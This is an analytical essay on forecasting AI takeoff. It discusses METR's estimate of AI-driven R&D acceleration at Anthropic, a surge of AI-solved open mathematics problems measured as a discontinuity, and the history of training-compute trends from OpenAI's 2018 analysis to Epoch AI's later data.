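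METR has also looked for the feedback loop directly. Its staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees there. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), benchmark scores suggest a speed-up of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up.

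By AI Impacts' measure, two years of progress in one year is a discontinuity of one year, but it is far more important as evidence about the feedback loop. It comes close to the quantitative evidence AI Impacts asked for in 2018, though it shows only that the loop has started, not how long it will last. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who expects recursive self-improvement soon, emphasised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR had seen no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. Outsiders can't check this well, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

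The size of the speed-up is also in some doubt. Bot Mutiny notes that the figure was only 1.4 across all developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Mowshowitz adds that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a single step up with Claude Mythos and otherwise an unchanged rate. The faster rate becomes clear only when the company's internal models are included.

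### Solved problems in mathematics

The best candidate for a large jump in AI is in mathematics. In December 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. This was more than from 1992 to 2025. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, used the company's internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem.

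The following conversion into years uses AI Impacts' method, but neither AI Impacts nor djbinder made it. The 34 years from 1992 to 2025 produced fewer than 32 solutions, so 32 solutions amount to more than 34 years of past progress. Subtracting the six months those 32 solutions took leaves a jump of at least 33 years.

An older AI Impacts page allows a second estimate. Asya Bergal, in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, found that notable conjectures had a half-life of 117 years, meaning that about half were still open 117 years after somebody posed them. At that rate, the time needed to reduce 100 open problems to 68 is

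117 × log₂(100/68) ≈ 65 years

Both results fall in the moderate range of 10 to 100 years. The jump looks robust, since the previous record for a full year was four solutions. The estimates differ partly because they use different lists. Bergal also warned that people may remember old conjectures better if somebody has solved them.

It is less clear whether this was a jump or the start of a faster rate of progress. AI Impacts' definition requires the progress to come on one occasion, and these results arrived over several months. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* lists an OpenAI disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July and ten more results in August. Measured month by month, this would be a series of smaller jumps, and after a few of them people would start to expect the new rate.

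Then in October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in one day. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the 372 include 90 from an AI-ranked list of 500 leading problems. If all 90 count as solved, the release equals about 33 years of progress at the rate implied by Bergal's half-life. But a company can collect results for weeks and publish them together, so the release date is weak evidence of how suddenly the ability appeared.

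The choice may matter less than it seems. Grace found sharp changes in the rate of progress in 15 of the historical trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. A jump is therefore often the first sign of a faster rate. The new rate on djbinder's list cannot last, because the remaining 68 problems would run out in just over a year. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) has warned that AI is mining good open problems like a non-renewable resource. He wrote that anyone can invent new problems, but that most would teach mathematicians nothing.

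One could object that djbinder picked the measure because it had already changed dramatically. With enough measures to choose from, one can find a jump in almost any field. This objection has some force against the exact list of 100, but not against counting solved conjectures in general, because AI Impacts had been collecting the dates of solutions since 2014, well before anyone could have known that AI would do well at solving conjectures.

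Selective reporting is a bigger problem for announced results than for djbinder's count, which has a fixed total of 100. To avoid it, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 difficult open problems in advance from those posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and gave five AI models $300 to spend on each. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them and the other models solved none. OpenAI's 372 results came from about 4,000 attempted problems. These success rates are still low, but Leech and colleagues estimate that each of OpenAI's results cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing, so a company can attempt thousands of problems and publish the ones it solves.

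This resembles the flight of 1919. AI had been getting better at mathematics for years, from school exercises to a silver-medal score at the Olympiad in 2024 and gold in 2025, but none of that improvement changed the number of famous open problems it had solved. Once AI was good enough to solve a few of them, that number rose within months as a result of years of earlier progress. The underlying ability may well have improved as continuously as Shah and Christiano expected.

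Even so, mathematicians had been trying to solve these problems for decades, and the jump is well over ten years. It therefore seems to meet the condition that AI Impacts set, when discussing AlphaZero, for considering further jumps around AGI more likely.

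## OpenAI's measurement of training compute

The number of solved problems can jump while the underlying ability improves smoothly, so forecasters have looked for a measure closer to the cause of progress. In May 2018 OpenAI published *AI and Compute*, by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, which measured the computing power used to train AI models. It named algorithms, data and computing power as three drivers of AI progress. The first two are hard to track, but anyone with enough detail about a model can count the operations used to train it.

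Amodei and Hernandez measured training compute, the total number of operations used to train one model. They thought this measure was more likely than chip speed or the size of the biggest data centre to reflect how powerful the best models were. Across 15 well-known results, they found that the compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It grew 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind published in October 2017. An 18-month doubling time would have produced only 12-fold growth. OpenAI first published the doubling time as 3.5 months, and an AI Impacts page records that figure alongside a line of best fit at 3.43 months.

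OpenAI later extended the record back to 1959. Until 2012, training compute doubled about every two years, roughly the pace of Moore's law, and the field's funding booms and busts hardly affected that rate. The later growth came partly from faster chips, but mostly from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. From 2012 to 2014, most results used one to eight graphics chips, and by 2016 large ones used 10 to 100.

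### Counting operations

AlexNet shows how the estimates work. A neural network makes a forward pass over each training example to produce an answer, then a backward pass to work out how to adjust itself. AlexNet's forward pass takes about 0.75 billion multiply-adds, each of which counts as two operations. The backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward pass, so the total is three times the forward cost. Training went through 1.2 million images 90 times:

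0.75 × 10⁹ × 2 × 3 × 1.2 × 10⁶ × 90 ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁷ operations

OpenAI, presumably using less rounded inputs, estimates that training AlexNet took 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations. It reports compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for one day, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, so AlexNet took 0.0054 petaflop/s-days.

When a paper leaves out such details, one can multiply chips by time instead. AlexNet trained for five to six days on two graphics chips, each with a top speed of 0.00158 petaflop/s. Chips rarely run at top speed, so OpenAI assumed that they averaged a third of it:

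2 × 0.00158 × 5.5 × ⅓ ≈ 0.0058 petaflop/s-days

The two answers differ by less than 10%. Estimates for other systems were rougher. For a system that searched automatically for good network designs, the two methods gave 22 and 31 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI multiplied its estimate for Google's translation system by 32, the geometric mean of 10 and 100, because the production model had far more data.

Amodei and Hernandez aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three, or a factor of ten for models from before 2012. A threefold error is less than two doublings, and there were about eighteen doublings between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, so errors of this size could not have produced the trend. The choice of models is a more serious weakness, especially at the end of the trend line.

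### How long it could last

OpenAI thought the trend could continue for several more years. Start-ups were designing chips specially for AI, and the largest training runs used hardware worth less than $10 million, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. Eventually cost would limit the number of chips and physics would limit their efficiency. OpenAI worded its forecast cautiously, saying it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop in the short term.

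Ryan Carey's *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018) estimated how long the growth in training compute could remain affordable. Compute per run was growing about tenfold a year, while its price fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so the largest run was becoming ten times more expensive every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million. If a technology company would spend at most $20 billion on one run, the trend could last another 3.5 to 4.5 years. The US government could spend $200 billion, about the same share of national output as the Manhattan Project, which would add about a year. Much cheaper chips might add three or four more. Carey concluded that the trend had to end within 3.5 to 10 years, unless AI made the economy grow at an extraordinary rate.

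He also asked how far the trend would go before it ended. By the median of the estimates he used, simulating a human brain for eighteen years would take about 7 million petaflop/s-days. An AI with that much compute and a learning algorithm as good as the brain's should be able to learn what an eighteen-year-old can. But the estimates ranged from 200 petaflop/s-days to 70 trillion, so the median is a very rough guide.

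People usually took OpenAI's data as a sign that powerful AI would come sooner. Ben Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, pointed out that the data could equally be a sign that it would come later. If compute had been growing faster than people realised, then each increase had produced less progress than they realised, and the growth was also harder to sustain. In that case, they should expect progress to slow down soon, at a disappointing level. Garfinkel added that the data covered only the projects with the most resources, so they are little help in predicting progress if it depends on how much compute a typical talented researcher has.

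OpenAI's own appendix gives some support to that last point. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, used 0.089 petaflop/s-days of training compute. AlphaGo Zero, from the same year, used about 20,000 times as much.

### What happened to the trend

At 3.4 months per doubling, compute doubles about 32 times in nine years, which is 3.6-billion-fold growth. AlphaGo Zero took about 1,860 petaflop/s-days (1.6 × 10²³ operations), so if the trend had held, the largest run by October 2026 would have taken about 6 × 10³² operations. The largest run in data from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, is Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶. This is 3,000 times as much as AlphaGo Zero but less than a millionth of the trend's projection. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026,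 hardly changes the comparison. Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI: AI Loops 101*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10²⁷ for it.

The trend broke almost as soon as OpenAI published it. GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, while continuing the trend would have required more than 500 times as much.

Carey's spending ceiling cannot explain this, because companies were spending far less than that. Even in 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train", Amodei said in a remark that Epoch AI quotes. Garfinkel was right that the growth would be hard to sustain, but the slowdown did not bring disappointing results. AI became far more capable with far less compute than the trend implied. GPT-6 Astra's training compute passed Carey's median figure for a human childhood, about 6 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly eight years after he wrote. He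 had expected this within 3.5 years if the trend held.

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) repeated OpenAI's analysis with 123 notable models and found a doubling time of 5.7 months for 2012 to 2022. The later end date explains much more of the difference from OpenAI's result than the larger sample does, because over almost the same years as OpenAI's the doubling time in the paper's data was 3.7 months. AlphaGo Zero and its sister program AlphaGo Master used over ten times as much compute as any earlier model, according to Epoch AI, and no other developer published a run of similar scale until 2020. They made OpenAI's trend line steeper because they came at the end of its period, whereas in a longer series they fall in the middle and make the later growth look slower.

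Sevilla and colleagues prefer to treat the very large models as a separate group that appeared in late 2015, when big companies began spending much more. The training compute of these models doubled every 9.9 months, while that of ordinary models kept doubling about every six months. By this account, OpenAI's trend line was too steep because it ran from the ordinary models up to the very large ones. This explanation is plausible, but they first chose the members of the large group by eye and then found a statistical threshold to match, and they acknowledge that the data allow other interpretations.

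More recent growth has been fast again. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models, the most advanced of their time, has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Developers have used more and better chips and trained models for longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training runs. It expects runs to stop getting longer around 2027, when they reach about nine months, because beyond that length developers would do better to wait for better chips and algorithms.

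The record for training compute may already be growing more slowly. It rose about 22-fold from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Grok 3 in February 2025, from 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to 4.6 × 10²⁶, or almost exactly fivefold a year. At that rate it would have reached about 6 × 10²⁷ nineteen months later, when GPT-6 Astra used only about twice as much compute as Grok 3. Companies keep most of these numbers secret, so a larger run may exist. The years after AlphaGo Zero are also a reason not to infer much from two or three record-holders.

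### Chip sales

The supply of chips is growing more slowly than the compute used in training runs has. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. In 2023 it had grown roughly sixfold. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

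| What grew | Period | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of well-known results | 1959–2012 | about 2 years | OpenAI |
| Training compute of the largest runs | 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | OpenAI |
| Training compute of notable models | 2012–2022 | 5.7 months | Sevilla and colleagues |
| Training compute of frontier language models | since 2020 | 5.2 months | Epoch AI |
| Computing power of chips sold per quarter | since 2024 | about 9 months | Epoch AI |

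Training compute can grow faster than chip sales for a while because the leading developers own only part of the world's AI chips and can buy a larger share. Epoch AI expects this to end within a few years, after which growth in training compute would depend on total chip production. It also notes that capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year. In 2018, OpenAI cited a total world hardware budget of $1 trillion a year as evidence that the limits on growth were far away.

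### From smooth compute to smooth takeoff

Shah had inferred a smoother takeoff from the smooth growth of compute, and the record mostly supports his premise. The jump to AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero was more than tenfold, but that was only about a year's growth at the rate OpenAI had measured. The rate can change sharply, though. The eighteen doublings between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero took five years, and at the earlier pace they would have taken 36. The pace changed because people decided to spend more and learned how to do it, which no one could have predicted by extrapolating past compute.

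The usual objection to the inference is that current methods may lack something essential. If they do, finding the missing insight could cause a jump in capabilities because of a hardware overhang. Shah replied that some neural network could presumably encode whatever was missing.

Shah's reply answers the claim that neural networks can never have the missing property, but a network with that property could still take too much compute to find. As a rough indication of what a blind search could require, simulating the evolution of nervous systems, Carey's most demanding milestone, would take at least 3 × 10²¹ petaflop/s-days, more than 200 trillion times as much as GPT-6 Astra's training. A good learning method would need vastly less compute, but finding one is the kind of insight the objection refers to. Shah's reply therefore works only if existing methods are good enough to make the search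 feasible.

The transformer's effects grew over several years as developers trained larger versions, and it did not cause a takeoff in 2017. Reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering, are harder to reconcile with continuous progress. Jared Kaplan explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training, does not capture what reinforcement learning adds. According to figures from Kaplan's post, given in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 had the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on an index of capability.

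Epoch AI finds that models without this kind of training improve by about 6 points a year on a similar index. If the two scales are comparable, o1's gain over GPT-4o equals about two and a half years of such progress. Both models came out in the same year, so the jump was roughly two years, which is small by AI Impacts' ten-year standard but large for a field moving this fast. Afterwards the best scores rose by 14 points a year. A new idea thus produced a modest jump and a faster trend, and neither would have been visible in a chart of pretraining compute.

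### Algorithms and the compute for running models

Better algorithms now make training compute an even weaker basis for forecasts. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he attributed much of the recent improvement to algorithms. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Another LessWrong user replied that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

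Even so, these models took less than a fifth of Grok 4's compute. Grok 4 had already shown the risk of ranking models by size. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, notes that Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model but was not markedly better than smaller ones such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

This also casts some doubt on the compute data. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI often estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. In tests on models with known compute, these estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. But the method assumes a fairly stable relation between compute and ability. If a company finds a much more efficient way to train, the method will overestimate how much compute its models used, and progress that came from algorithms will be attributed to compute.

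Training compute also leaves out the compute used to run a model. A reasoning model can do better on hard problems by working longer, and a company with more chips can run more copies at once. Jason Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the raw computing power of its chips grew 2.6-fold. Jaime Sevilla (2026) finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for running models appears to be growing much faster than supply. A forecast based only on training compute could therefore underestimate what a model can do with enough chips, and overestimate how soon everyone will be able to use it that way.

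Algorithmic progress still depends partly on compute, because researchers need it to test their ideas. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and much of such spending across the industry goes to experiments. Total compute is therefore probably a better guide to progress than the largest training run, and it too has grown fairly steadily. But AI now does part of the algorithmic research, which is a problem for Shah's inference. McCandlish expects this to speed up progress even if training runs hardly grow, in which case a smooth compute curve would give little warning of the acceleration.
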